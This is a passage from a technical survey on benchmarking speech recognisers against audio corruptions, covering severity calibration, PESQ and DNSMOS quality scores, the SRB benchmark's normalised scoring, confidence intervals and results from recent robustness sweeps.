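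Fixed levels are easier to interpret in a corruption sweep because each point on the curve has one known strength. Sampled levels also work if the tester logs the value drawn for each recording. Shao and colleagues released their corrupted audio, so others can at least test on identical recordings.

### How PESQ and DNSMOS work

PESQ and DNSMOS both predict a mean opinion score, the average rating that listeners would give a recording on a scale from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). PESQ dates from 2001, and its designers built it for telephone networks and codecs. It compares the damaged recording with the clean one:

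1. It brings both recordings to the same level and filters them.
2. It estimates the delay between them, one stretch of speech at a time, and lines them up.
3. It converts each short frame into loudness values in frequency bands that imitate human hearing.
4. It subtracts the clean values from the damaged ones and averages the differences into a disturbance $D$. A further term, $A$, gives extra weight to sound that the damage added.
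5. It combines the two:

$$\text{PESQ} = 4.5 - 0.1\,D - 0.0309\,A$$

DNSMOS is a neural network that estimates speech quality from the damaged recording alone, after training on recordings that people had rated. Its developers made it to judge noise-removal software, so the training recordings were mostly noisy speech and speech with the noise removed. Its estimates are probably less reliable for a voice shifted by an octave or slowed to half speed.

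Neither program estimates how many words a listener would understand. A hiss can be unpleasant without hiding any words. On the DNSMOS scale that Shah and colleagues used, white noise with a thousandth of the speech's power scores 70, almost the same as the 71 for everyday sounds from ESC-50 with as much power as the speech.

### The quality estimates in SRB

SRB's rescaled quality scores, where higher means worse, have an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 25. The table shows four of the 22 ladders and the combined score the benchmark uses.

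| Corruption | Estimate | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowed speech | DNSMOS | 17.6 | 29.7 | 43.6 | 66.7 |
| | PESQ | 85.7 | 85.9 | 85.8 | 86.2 |
| | Combined | 50.7 | 57.0 | 64.3 | 72.7 |
| Environmental noise | DNSMOS | 51.8 | 59.2 | 72.7 | 91.4 |
| | PESQ | 39.7 | 58.7 | 76.6 | 84.1 |
| | Combined | 50.5 | 61.5 | 76.0 | 88.5 |
| Slower tempo | DNSMOS | 18.4 | 21.6 | 26.7 | 35.1 |
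| | PESQ | 81.3 | 84.5 | 85.1 | 85.5 |
| | Combined | 48.7 | 51.8 | 54.5 | 50.1 |
| Echo | DNSMOS | 39.0 | 36.3 | 36.0 | 34.9 |
| | PESQ | 71.2 | 72.6 | 71.7 | 67.9 |
| | Combined | 54.1 | 53.4 | 52.8 | 50.6 |

PESQ gives slowed speech about 86 at every level because its alignment step can correct a delay but not a change of speed. At 0.875×, a 4-second recording ends more than half a second late, so PESQ compares each sound with a different part of the original. *An evaluation of intrusive instrumental intelligibility metrics* (2017) notes that many measures that use a clean reference require aligned signals, and that one of its datasets originally had an offset between the clean and the damaged recordings. A tester can remove a constant offset by shifting one of the recordings. For slowed speech, a tester could restore the alignment by slowing the clean original by the same factor, but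 PESQ would then be comparing the slowed recording with itself.

Averaging the two estimates carries PESQ's error into the combined score. The mildest slowdown scores 50.7, about the same as the mildest environmental noise at 50.5, although DNSMOS rates the slowdown as far less harmful. The noise score is also doubtful. Shah and colleagues list separate scores for three of their four noise collections, and at the same 30 dB these are only 22 to 26. For all four to average 50.5, the fourth would need a score of about 129, higher than any combined score in the benchmark. Judged by the three listed scores, the mildest slowdown looks about twice as damaging as the mildest noise.

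The two programs' scores differ most clearly on synthetic speech. SRB includes sentences that a speech synthesiser generated from the original transcripts. They score 15.7 on DNSMOS, one of the best scores in the benchmark, but 83.4 on PESQ because they don't line up with the human recordings. The combined score of 49.6 doesn't describe the sound quality or the difficulty of the words.

A severity ladder is monotone if each level does at least as much harm as the one before. Four of SRB's 22 ladders (echo, slower tempo, simulated rooms and lowered pitch) are not monotone by the combined score. The echo ladder probably fails because its levels change the delay and not the strength. For slower tempo, both estimates get worse from level 3 to level 4, yet the combined score improves from 54.5 to 50.1. A plain average can't improve when both estimates get worse, so one of the figures is probably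 wrong. A falling quality score doesn't prove that recognisers make fewer errors at that level, so testers should check the order of their levels against the error rates of several recognisers.

These problems affect any measure that divides errors by the quality score, as NWERD does. The division is meant to give errors on badly damaged speech less weight. With the combined scores, an extra error on the mildest slowdown counts the same as one on the mildest environmental noise. With DNSMOS alone, the error on slowed speech would count nearly three times as much.

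The weights also depend on the arbitrary choice of 50 as the average score. Music at 30 dB scores 22.3 and white noise at 0 dB scores 100.9, so an error under music gets 4.5 times the weight of an error under white noise. If Shah and colleagues had set the average to 100 and kept the same spread, the scores would be 72.3 and 150.9, and the ratio would be only 2.1. Adding a new corruption to the benchmark would also change the scores of all the old ones, because it would change the average.

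PESQ needs a clean original, which real recordings don't have, so their scores come from DNSMOS alone, including the 100.1 for dinner parties recorded with distant microphones. An average over real and simulated conditions therefore combines errors weighted in two different ways.

The division doesn't change how recognisers rank on one corruption at one level, since it divides all their results by the same number. It can change how they rank when results are averaged over several corruptions.

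### Severity measured by a recogniser

A tester could instead choose the SNR, RT60 and speed at which a reference recogniser reaches WERs of, say, 10%, 20% and 40%. That would put every corruption on one scale, in the same unit as the results. But the levels would reflect the reference's weaknesses. Canary, for example, is unusually sensitive to echo, so if it were the reference, a faint echo would count as severe and the benchmark would contain hardly any strong echo. The reference itself would by definition have the same WER on every corruption at a given level.

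Tran and colleagues scored each model by dividing its errors by those of a simple reference neural network. On emotional speech, one of their partly quantum networks scored 1.99 for white noise, meaning about twice the reference's errors, and 0.88 for pitch shift. The white-noise score looks so poor partly because the reference handled noise well, with an accuracy above 85% at every level.

The same circularity is less obvious in programs that use a recogniser to predict how much people will understand. *Intelligibility prediction with a pretrained noise-robust automatic speech recognition model* (2023) describes one that measures a recogniser's uncertainty about its transcript and uses an S-shaped curve to convert that into predicted intelligibility. It may predict listeners' scores well, but if it were used to set severity levels for testing other recognisers, those levels would again depend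 on a single recogniser.

Recognisers also make mistakes that people don't. In a pilot study for *AI-Guided Learning*, people and wav2vec 2.0 transcribed English sentences at eight playback speeds. Above normal speed, the people's scores and the recogniser's had a correlation of 0.99, which *AI-Guided Learning* presents as strong evidence that a recogniser can stand in for a listener. But the correlation covers only a few speeds, and two curves that both fall steadily will nearly always correlate closely. On slowed speech, the people's scores fell much less than the recogniser's. Kim, Chernyak and colleagues found in *Automatic recognition of second language speech-in-noise* that Whisper was at least as accurate as human listeners, but its responses differed substantially from theirs, especially in heavy noise.

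### Levels that are too easy or too hard

A severity level that adds almost no errors can't separate good recognisers. The hardest room setting used by Ginjala and colleagues, reverberation with an RT60 of 1.0 second, raised the WER of Qwen3-ASR-1.7B by only 0.3 points, so even a recogniser unaffected by reverberation would show an increase only 0.3 points smaller.

A corruption that is too easy alone may be informative when combined with another. *Model-Guided Design of Low-Context Speech Probes for Cochlear Synaptopathy* (2026), a study of a type of hearing damage, set the noise for each listener at the SNR where they understood half the words. Compressing the speech in time by 40% lowered scores by about 2 percentage points in quiet, a drop that could be due to chance, but by 11.7 points in the noise. The listeners with hearing difficulties did significantly worse than the control group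 only when noise and compression were combined.

At the other extreme, a level can be so hard that real differences disappear. Ginjala and colleagues compared ethnic groups by dividing the WER of the worst-served group by that of the best-served one. When they silenced 30% of the audio, this ratio fell for all nine recognisers to between 36% and 79% of its value on clean speech. The recognisers were now failing every group, so the smaller ratio does not mean they had become fairer in any useful sense.

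Some levels may be too hard for people as well. Lippmann and Carlson (1997), in *Speech recognition by humans and machines under conditions with severe channel variability*, report that people readily understand speech containing only the frequencies below 3,000 Hz, or only those above 1,000 Hz. The first two low-pass levels in SRB keep at least roughly that much, but the last two, at 1,666 and 500 Hz, keep less. The high-pass filter already keeps less at level 2, which removes everything below 1,333 Hz. People may still understand speech at some of these harder levels, but a tester can't assume so.

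### Calibrating levels with listeners

Severity levels could mean the same thing for every corruption if testers set them by how many words people understand. Hearing specialists already do this for noise with the speech reception threshold, the SNR at which a listener recognises half the words. A tester plays sentences at several SNRs, counts the correct words and fits a curve such as

$$P(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(x - x_{50})}}$$

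where $P(x)$ is the share of words recognised at an SNR of $x$, $x_{50}$ is the threshold and $k$ sets how steep the curve is. Suppose the threshold is −6 dB and $k$ is 0.5 per decibel. Listeners then recognise 95% of the words at about 0 dB and 80% at about −3 dB. A tester could call these two points and the threshold mild, moderate and severe. All three lie within 6 dB of each other, less than one step of SRB's noise ladder.

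The same percentages would work for RT60, speed or a filter's cut-off. A corruption has no severe level if people still understand nearly everything at its strongest setting.

None of the benchmarks in the first table sets its levels this way. The closest precedent in speech recognition is *Hearing deficits of transformer-based ASR for anechoic and spatial signals* (Hoffner, Weihe and colleagues, 2025), which measured Whisper's speech reception threshold using sentences designed to diagnose hearing loss. It compared Whisper with human listeners in German and English, and for German it also tested different rooms, with reverberation and noise from a particular location. The gap between two such thresholds is in decibels, which is easier to interpret than a difference in WER at an arbitrary level.

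Speech disorder researchers have used intelligibility to reconcile datasets with different severity labels. *Training-Free Cross-Lingual Dysarthria Severity Assessment via Phonological Subspace Analysis* (2026) counts speech as mildly impaired if listeners understand 85% to 94% of it, moderately impaired at 70% to 84%, and severely impaired below 70%. It could apply these ranges only to datasets with intelligibility scores. The others kept their original labels, so "moderate" may still mean different things across the study's datasets.

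Calibration results depend on who listens. *Mapping ASR systems onto the human auditory spectrum* tested speakers of Arabic in noise at −10 dB. Blind listeners recognised 85% of the speech, sighted listeners with normal hearing 60%, and listeners with impaired hearing 25%. By the limits used for speech disorders, the same noise would be mild for the blind listeners and severe for the other two groups.

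Testers can't simply borrow thresholds from published experiments. *Employing Deep Learning Model to Evaluate Speech Information in Acoustic Simulations* tried to compare Whisper with published human scores on speech processed to imitate hearing implants. The studies used different sentences, noises and procedures, and some gave listeners hours of practice, so the absolute scores weren't comparable.

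Online listeners are easier to recruit than laboratory ones, but their results are less precise. In *Comparison of remote experiments using crowdsourcing and laboratory experiments on speech intelligibility* (2021), 29 remote listeners scored lower and varied more than 14 laboratory listeners. Playback volume was probably not the main reason, since a 20 dB difference had little effect in the laboratory. The instructions also matter. The 20 listeners in *Too Good to Be True* (2026) could pause and replay recordings that lasted 11 seconds on average. This suits a comparison with software that processes a whole file, but it is unlike conversation, where a listener hears each word only once.

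A modest amount of listening could calibrate a whole benchmark. SRB has 22 ladders of four levels, or 88 conditions. If every word were an independent trial, 400 words per condition would put each score within about 5 percentage points of the true value. That comes to 35,200 words, or about 3,500 ten-word sentences, which would take listeners about 29 hours in total at 30 seconds per sentence. But words aren't independent, because hearing some words in a sentence helps listeners guess the others. A careful study might therefore need several times as many words, and would have to repeat the work for each language.

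## Building and scoring a corruption benchmark

After choosing corruptions and severity levels, a tester still has to choose the speech to corrupt, control the random choices, run the recognisers and reduce hundreds of error rates to a few scores. Each decision can change which recogniser scores best. SRB is a useful example because it changed substantially between drafts. The first draft, in 2024, had 69 perturbations, and the version published in 2025 had 114 scenarios.

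### Choosing the speech and the conditions

Noise that is already in a "clean" recording mixes with whatever the tester adds, and mistakes in its transcript count as errors. Shah and colleagues therefore recommend high-quality audio with accurate transcripts. They corrupted three test sets:

| Test set | Recordings | Hours | Speakers | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech (clean test set) | 2,620 | 5.4 | 40 | English audiobooks |
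| TED-LIUM 3 | 1,155 | 3.8 | 16 | TED talks |
| Multilingual LibriSpeech | 2,385 | 10 | 20 | Spanish audiobooks |

The first draft used only audiobooks. The talks add variety in vocabulary and pronunciation, but recognisers make more errors on them even without corruption. Whisper large-v2 has a WER of 3.9% on the LibriSpeech audiobooks and 12.0% on the talks, and Canary has 1.7% and 10.2%.

Shah and colleagues test 114 conditions, which they call both "scenarios" and "perturbations". One count that fits their tables starts with 22 corruptions at four severity levels each. Environmental noise counts four times because it uses four noise collections, which brings the total to 100 conditions. Two kinds of adversarial attack at four levels each add eight. The last six are accented speech, synthetic speech, and near and distant recordings of both meetings and dinner parties. Applying the first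 100 conditions to all 19 hours of clean speech gives each recogniser about 1,900 hours of audio to transcribe, so extra severity levels add a lot of computation.

WildASR covers fewer corruptions in more languages. Tay and colleagues started with recordings of people reading aloud and conversing, removed unintelligible ones, evened out the loudness and checked the transcripts by hand. Their English set has 947 base recordings, each in 13 corrupted versions: three levels of reverberation, three microphone distances, two telephone codecs, four patterns of noise gap and one level of clipping. Every level contains the same sentences, so differences between levels can't come from some having easier sentences.

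### Fixing the random choices

Adding white noise, noise clips or room responses involves random choices, so two testers who follow the same recipe get different audio. Setting a seed, a number that makes a random generator repeat its sequence, helps on one computer, but a new software version or a different file order can still pair a recording with a different noise clip. Saving a list of the clip, start point and gain used for each recording is safer, and publishing the corrupted audio is safest.

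Shah and colleagues published most of their benchmark data and encourage developers to test on it. They left out the corrupted TED talks, whose licence forbids distributing altered versions, and the adversarial attacks, which a tester must compute separately for each recogniser.

The first draft of SRB also measured how much the random draws matter. Shah and colleagues corrupted each recording with 30 draws of white noise and 30 environmental noises, all at an SNR of 10 dB, and computed the variance of the WER across draws:

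$$\text{WERV} = \text{Var}_{k=1..K}\left[\text{WER}^{(k)}\right]$$

Here $\text{WER}^{(k)}$ is the error rate over the whole test set with draw $k$, and $K$ is 30. The large HuBERT model was stable with both kinds of noise. The English-only Whisper tiny had the second-lowest variance with environmental noise but the second-highest with white noise. Small differences between draws should mostly cancel out over thousands of recordings, so a high variance probably means the model occasionally produces runaway text.

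### Transcribing and cleaning up the text

The recogniser's settings are also part of the benchmark, because they can change the scores. Tay and colleagues sampled tokens with a little randomness (a temperature of 0.2), so a second run could give slightly different transcripts. They also stopped each output at 2,048 tokens. A higher limit would let a model stuck in a loop insert more words, which would raise its WER.

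For models that take written instructions, the wording can greatly affect error rates. Tay and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro ten paraphrases of the same transcription request. On Chinese children's speech, its error rates had a standard deviation of 46.1 points across the ten. In English the standard deviation never exceeded 0.6 points, so a developer who tested the instruction only in English would have missed the problem.

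Before scoring, Shah and colleagues remove punctuation and convert everything to lower case, but these steps don't change numerals, so "25" for "twenty five" counts as two errors. If the recogniser outputs "25" for both the clean and the corrupted recording, subtracting the clean WER removes these false errors. But if the corruption makes it omit the number entirely, that also counts as two errors, so the subtraction hides a real failure.

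### From transcripts to scores

SRB pools the errors from all recordings before dividing:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{\sum_i (S_i + D_i + I_i)}{\sum_i N_i}$$

Averaging the WERs of single recordings can give a very different result from pooling their errors. Suppose a recogniser makes one error in a 20-word sentence and four in a two-word reply. The pooled WER is 5/22, or 23%, while the average of 5% and 200% is 102.5%. The average is higher because it gives both recordings equal weight, whereas pooling weights them by word count.

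Two simple scores compare corruption $c$ at severity $s$ with the clean run. WER degradation (WERD) is the difference in points, and relative degradation divides it by the clean WER:

$$\text{WERD}_{c,s} = \text{WER}_{c,s} - \text{WER}_{\text{clean}}, \qquad \text{RD}_{c,s} = \frac{\text{WERD}_{c,s}}{\text{WER}_{\text{clean}}}$$

Image testing supplied a third. For their photograph benchmark, Hendrycks and Dietterich added up a model's error rates $E$ over all severity levels and divided by the total for a fixed reference model, an older network called AlexNet:

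$$\text{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_s E_{c,s}}{\sum_s E^{\text{ref}}_{c,s}}$$

This is the corruption error, and its average over all corruptions is the mean corruption error (mCE). The division keeps the hardest corruptions from dominating the average. In the first draft of SRB, Shah and colleagues used a similar score, with WER as the error rate and DeepSpeech, an early neural recogniser, as the reference. They divided at each severity level separately, which gives mild levels more influence than dividing the totals.

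In the published version they replaced the reference recogniser with an estimate of how much the corruption lowers audio quality. If $Q_{c,s}$ is that estimate and $n$ is the number of conditions, normalised WER degradation is

$$\text{NWERD} = \frac{100}{n} \sum_{c,s} \frac{\text{WERD}_{c,s}}{Q_{c,s}}$$

The factor of 100 follows from Canary's scores on accented Spanish, where a WERD of 205 and an NWERD of 700 imply a quality score of about 29.

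Which recogniser appears more robust can depend on which of these scores is used. Suppose recogniser A's WER rises from 2% on clean speech to 6% on corrupted speech, while recogniser B's rises from 8% to 13%. The reference recogniser has a WER of 20% on the corrupted speech, and the quality score is 50.

| Score | Model A | Model B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| WERD | 4 points | 5 points | A |
| Relative degradation | 200% | 62.5% | B |
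| Corruption error | 0.30 | 0.65 | A |
| NWERD | 8 | 10 | A |

A's WER rises by fewer points than B's but by a larger proportion. WERD is easier to interpret because it is the number of extra mistakes per 100 words. Relative degradation penalises a recogniser for doing well on clean speech and is undefined when the clean WER is zero. Corruption error instead favours a recogniser that does well on clean speech. If A's WER had risen from 2% to 12%, twice B's rise in points, its corruption error of 0.60 would still be lower than B's. Testers should therefore publish the clean and corrupted WERs, from which readers can compute any of these scores except NWERD.

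### Why adding a corruption changes old scores

NWERD has a further complication besides the flaws in the quality estimates themselves. If $d$ is the raw damage to a condition's quality, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of $d$ over all conditions, the rescaling that Shah and colleagues use is

$$Q = 50 + 25\,\frac{d - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Adding a corruption shifts $\mu$ and $\sigma$, which can reverse a ranking. For example, a small benchmark might have three corruptions with estimated listener ratings of 3.5, 2.5 and 1.5, and then add a fourth with a rating of 1.0. The raw damage $d$ is the negative of the rating.

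| Corruption | $Q$ before | $Q$ after | WERD, model X | WERD, model Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 19.4 | 14.2 | 1 | 3 |
| Medium | 50.0 | 40.2 | 5 | 5 |
| Severe | 80.6 | 66.3 | 19 | 10 |
| New | – | 79.3 | 20 | 20 |

Before the new corruption is added, Y has the better NWERD, at 12.6 against 12.9 for X. Afterwards X is ahead, at 18.3 against 18.5, although the two models do equally well on the new corruption and their transcripts of the old ones haven't changed. The new corruption makes the mild one seem milder relative to the others, so X's advantage on the mild one counts for more.

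Adding one condition to SRB's hundred or so would have a much smaller effect, but adding a whole category could matter. Benchmark developers can avoid the problem by computing $\mu$ and $\sigma$ once and keeping them for later versions. Even on a fixed scale, a condition two standard deviations below the mean gets a $Q$ of zero, making it impossible to divide by $Q$. On the PESQ scale, SRB's mildest treble boost comes close, at 2.4.

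### Scoring without WER

MMCBench, the benchmark of Zhang and colleagues, compares a recogniser's transcripts of clean and corrupted audio with each other, so it needs no reference transcripts. A language model converts each transcript into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, $e(t)$, and the score adds up the average cosine similarity for 16 corruptions:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{c=1}^{16} 100 \cdot \overline{\cos\left(e(t_{\text{clean}}),\, e(t_c)\right)}$$

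Whisper Large scored 1,387.5 out of a maximum of 1,600, an average similarity of 0.87. The method makes it easy to test on unlabelled speech, but it gives consistent transcripts high scores even when they are poor. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their similarity model is more sensitive to changes in meaning than to small changes of wording.

Two of the 16 corruptions, repeating part of the recording and silencing part of it, can change which words are audible. A recogniser that accurately transcribes the repeated words gets a worse score as a result.

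Zhang and colleagues test each recogniser at light and heavy severity on two sets of recordings from Common Voice, a collection of speech recorded by volunteers. One set is random, and the other, the hard set, contains 1,000 recordings on which corruption most changed the transcripts of three baseline models. Those three models are also among the recognisers tested, but the scores don't clearly show that this selection put them at a disadvantage. Under heavy corruption, the base wav2vec 2.0 model, one of the three, scored 94 points lower on the hard set than on the random one, while Whisper Large scored 184 points lower.

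TELEVAL tests spoken answers to spoken questions, so it measures the effect of a corruption on the final answer. Li and colleagues play factual questions in Chinese under 11 acoustic conditions and mark a reply correct if it contains one of several acceptable strings. Their robustness score is the average accuracy under the worst-case conditions, so it also depends on what the model knows. SpeechGPT-2.0-preview scored 10.7%, but it answered only 9.9% of the questions in the basic knowledge test, so its low score may reflect a lack of knowledge rather than sensitivity to corruption. Mimo-Audio-Instruct did better under the worst-case conditions (57.0%) than on basic knowledge (46.1%), which suggests that the two tests' questions differ in difficulty. The drop in accuracy from clean speech on the same questions, which Li and colleagues also plot, is a better measure of robustness.

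### What averages hide

A single extreme result can dominate an average. Shah and colleagues report that Canary's average NWERD on SRB's Spanish speech is 120, the worst of six recognisers. Nearly all of that comes from its score of 700 on accented speech. Without the accent category, Canary's average is 24, and only Whisper large-v2 does better.

The grouping of conditions also affects the overall score. SRB averages its category scores. Its white noise category has four conditions and special effects has 44, so one level of white noise counts as much as 11 levels of special effects. A developer who cares about telephone calls or meeting rooms should reweight the results toward those conditions.

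Insertions cause the most extreme WERs. A program that returned an empty transcript for every recording would have a WER of 100%, so anything higher is worse by this measure than no output. On dinner-party speech recorded with distant microphones, the WER of SpeechT5, an encoder-decoder model, was 528 points higher than on clean audiobooks. DeepSpeech is a CTC model and so not prone to generating long stretches of extra text. Its WER rose by only 91 points, although it may have transcribed very few words correctly.

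Capping each recording's WER at 100% prevents such outliers from dominating, but then a blank transcript and thousands of invented words look equally bad. Another option is to include correct words, $H$, and insertions in the denominator:

$$\frac{S + D + I}{H + S + D + I}$$

This score, the match error rate, can't exceed 100%. Reporting insertions separately is simpler and gives a developer more information. Leaving out very short recordings also limits the effect of insertions. Shah and colleagues removed recordings of fewer than three words from the meeting and dinner-party data because they are often fillers.

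Counting wrong words also doesn't measure how much the meaning changes. Tay and colleagues give the example of "no I can" transcribed as "no I can't", where one wrong word reverses the meaning. For their tests of difficult language, they therefore add a hallucination error rate, which estimates how often a transcript contains invented content. On speech that mixes Chinese and English, Nova 2 had an ordinary error rate of 33.7% and a hallucination error rate of 68.4%.

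### The 90th percentile and its elbow

Tay and colleagues propose tracking the worst recordings as severity increases. They applied increasing reverberation to English and Chinese sentences, transcribed them with Qwen2-Audio, and plotted the pooled error rate and the 90th percentile (P90), the error rate that the worst tenth of recordings exceed. The pooled rate grew gradually, while P90 climbed faster and the spread between recordings widened. A user whose recordings fall in that tenth would find the system unreliable at a reverberation level where the pooled error rate still looked acceptable.

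They call the point where P90 starts to rise more steeply the elbow, and suggest using it to limit the distortion a product accepts or to decide when the product should decline to transcribe. They find it with a knee-detection method. A common one draws a straight line between the ends of the curve and picks the point farthest below it. For example, if P90 is 20%, 24%, 35% and 80% at RT60s of 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6 seconds, the line passes through 40% at 0.8 seconds and 60% at 1.2 seconds. P90 is 16 points below the line at 0.8 seconds and 25 points below it at 1.2 seconds, so the elbow is at 1.2 seconds.

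The elbow's location depends on the range of the sweep. If the tester had stopped at an RT60 of 1.2 seconds, the same method would have put the elbow at 0.8 seconds. The method would also find an elbow in a curve where the error rate rose only from 6% to 8%, even though such a small rise isn't a failure. An elbow can therefore show where failures accelerate, but a product team should set its limit by the error rate it can tolerate. The team would also need to estimate RT60 from users' audio, since users won't have measured their rooms.

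### Confidence intervals and paired comparisons

A test set is a sample of possible speech, so small differences between scores may be due to chance. The bootstrap estimates how large such chance differences could be:

1. For each recording, store the number of reference words and the errors on its clean and corrupted versions.
2. Draw as many recordings as the test set contains, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
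3. Compute WERD for this new set, keeping each recording's two versions together.
4. Repeat at least 1,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Goswami resampled pairs this way to get the confidence interval for Whisper small in reverberation. Li and colleagues used 1,000 resamples to check the rankings of five models on three of their conversational tasks. Some intervals overlapped, so the order of models with similar scores was uncertain.

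Comparing two recognisers also works best in pairs. Both find the same sentences difficult, so much of the chance variation cancels when the tester subtracts one score from the other on each resample. If the two WERs have standard errors $\text{SE}_A$ and $\text{SE}_B$ and a correlation of $r$ across resamples, the standard error of their difference is

$$\text{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2 - 2r\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B}$$

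If two results each have a standard error of 1 point and a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of their difference is 0.63 points. Treating them as independent would give 1.41 points. A difference of 2 points is convincing with a standard error of 0.63 but not with one of 1.41.

Recordings by the same speaker aren't independent, though. If recordings by one speaker have a correlation of $\rho$ and each speaker contributes $m$ of them, the variance grows by a factor of about $1 + (m-1)\rho$. LibriSpeech's clean test set has about 65 recordings per speaker, so a $\rho$ of only 0.05 makes the variance about four times as large and the interval about twice as wide. Resampling whole speakers instead of recordings accounts for this, although 16 speakers, as in the TED talks, are too few for a precise interval.

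A large benchmark also makes false discoveries more likely. If two recognisers were equally good in all 114 of SRB's scenarios, testing each scenario at the usual 5% level would still show a significant difference in about six, on average.

### Checking the metric

*Whisper-RIR-Mega*, the reverberation benchmark with implausibly high error rates on clean audiobooks, shows why testers should check their scoring code. Goswami tested five Whisper models on 1,600 clean recordings and a reverberant version of each. The clean results were:

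| Model | WER (%) | WER × 1,600 recordings | CER (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 54.88 | 878 | 3.72 |
| Base | 46.50 | 744 | 3.08 |
| Small | 35.88 | 574 | 2.05 |
| Medium | 30.06 | 481 | 1.90 |
| Large-v3 | 29.00 | 464 | 3.07 |

The WER and CER for the tiny model are inconsistent with each other. An English word and the space after it average about five and a half characters. If each wrong character were in a different word, a CER of 3.7% would mean a WER of about 20%. One missing or extra space can cause two word errors, but even if every error were of that kind, the WER would only reach about 41%.

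The WERs also have a suspicious pattern. All ten, clean and reverberant, equal a whole number divided by 1,600, to the two decimals printed. Only 16% of two-decimal figures do, so the probability of all ten doing so by chance is about one in 90 million. Two of the ten CERs fit the pattern, about as many as expected by chance.

The "WER" is most likely the share of recordings with at least one error. This could happen if the scoring program treated each transcript as a single long word. The size of the figures also fits this explanation. If 2% of words were wrong at random, about a third of 20-word sentences would contain an error, close to the 29% for large-v3. If so, the tiny model's "reverb penalty" of 15.5 points means that 248 more recordings had some error, and it is a poor measure of how many more words were wrong. This is an inference from the published numbers, but Goswami released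 the evaluation code, so others can check it.

Three quick tests would catch most mistakes of this kind. Scoring the reference transcripts against themselves should give a word error rate of 0%, and scoring empty transcripts should give 100%. A 20-word sentence with one wrong word should give 5%. A program that counts the recordings that contain any error, instead of counting wrong words, would pass the first two tests but return 100% on the third.

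## What corruption sweeps have found

Recognisers with almost the same error rate on clean speech can differ by tens of points on corrupted speech. In the largest recent sweep to show this, *FFASR* (September 2026), Saini, Bezzam and colleagues recorded 15 people reading English sentences in an echo-free chamber, placed the recordings in 14 simulated furnished rooms with other sounds playing, and ran 24 openly available recognisers on the results. The table gives the WERs of the top 15.

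| Condition | Mean (%) | Lowest (%) | Highest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close microphone, no room or noise | 4.4 | 3.8 | 5.4 |
| Distant microphone, SNR of 14 dB or more | 10.1 | 6.7 | 15.1 |
| Distant microphone, SNR of 8 to 12 dB | 20.5 | 13.9 | 29.5 |
| Distant microphone, SNR of −2 to 6 dB | 41.3 | 28.4 | 57.0 |

The range widens from 1.6 points on clean speech to 28.6. The clean-speech range is narrow partly because the table leaves out the weaker systems. The first step, from 4.4% to 10.1%, adds room acoustics and noise together, so it doesn't show how much each contributes. WER rose by a further 1.3 to 2.7 points when the person talking moved around the room.

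FFASR excludes commercial systems that run only on their owners' servers, because testing them would mean sending out the secret recordings. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), a November comparison of dictation systems, includes several. Zoom's recogniser and OpenAI's GPT-Live had WERs of 7.4% and 7.3% on quiet English, but 34.7% and 8.8% on whispered English (the 95% confidence interval for the difference is 10 to 52 points). Whispering is a way of speaking, not a corruption, but the quiet results alone would not have revealed this gap.

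No recogniser leads every recent sweep. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B was the most robust in the study by Ginjala and colleagues and in *Mind the Accent Gap* (2026), which tested British accents for financial voice assistants. But in *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?* (2026), a test on meetings, noise raised the WER of Qwen3-ASR-1.7B by 10.3 points, compared with 5.4 for ElevenLabs' Scribe v2.

### Which corruptions do the most harm

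*Mind the Accent Gap* reports an average WER across its recognisers of 6.0% on clean speech, 9.8% with reverberation, 11.8% with noise, 12.9% over a telephone channel, 20.0% with overlapping speech and 28.6% with several corruptions combined. Ginjala and colleagues also found that reverberation was milder than noise for the recognisers with a language prior, and that silenced chunks were far worse than either.

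Which corruption harms recognition most depends on the severity levels tested. In *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, noise at 10 dB had little effect on overall WER, while strong reverberation raised it for some models. Without a common severity scale, a claim that recognisers handle reverberation better than noise applies only to the rooms and SNRs tested.

Two corruptions together can do more harm than the sum of their separate effects. Gündüz (2026), in *Winning the Leaderboard, Losing the Distribution*, reports results for 100 Turkish sentences in 20 versions: clean, with noise at three SNRs, compressed at four bit rates with Opus (a codec for internet calls), and with all 12 combinations of noise and compression. The unmodified large-v3-turbo version of Whisper had these average WERs:

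| Condition | WER (%) | Rise from clean (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 6.6 | – |
| Opus only | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Noise only | 9.1 | 2.6 |
| Noise and Opus | 13.0 | 6.5 |

If the effects of noise and a low-bitrate codec simply added up, together they would raise the error rate by about 3.1 points, but the actual increase is twice that. One likely reason is that the codec has to use some of its few bits to encode the noise. A sweep that applies one corruption at a time would therefore understate the errors on a call from a noisy street.

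### Robustness in one condition or language doesn't predict another

On WildASR, the four-language benchmark by Tay and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro has an average error rate of 3.8% on clean read sentences and 61.2% on conversation with noise gaps. Part of that difference comes from the conversation itself, since the seven recognisers had average error rates between 14.6% and 19.9% on uncorrupted conversation, depending on the language. But Gemini 3 Pro was among the least affected by reverberation on read sentences, so a tester who had tried only that combination would have expected it to cope well.

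Qwen2-Audio's ranking varies even more. On accented Chinese its error rate was 7.5%, while the other six recognisers ranged from 37.9% to 62.5%. On accented English it had the highest error rate of the seven, at 6.8%. Tay and colleagues suggest that its training data covers Chinese more broadly. On Korean, reverberation and far-field recording raised its errors far more than those of most other systems.

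How robust Whisper appears also depends on the test. *When De-noising Hurts* (2025) compared four models on medical speech. Whisper deteriorated most, with its error score rising by up to about 9.7 points in white noise. Parakeet deteriorated second most, while Gemini and Parrotlet-a stayed fairly stable. Light noise slightly improved some models' scores, so very small differences at mild levels may mean little.

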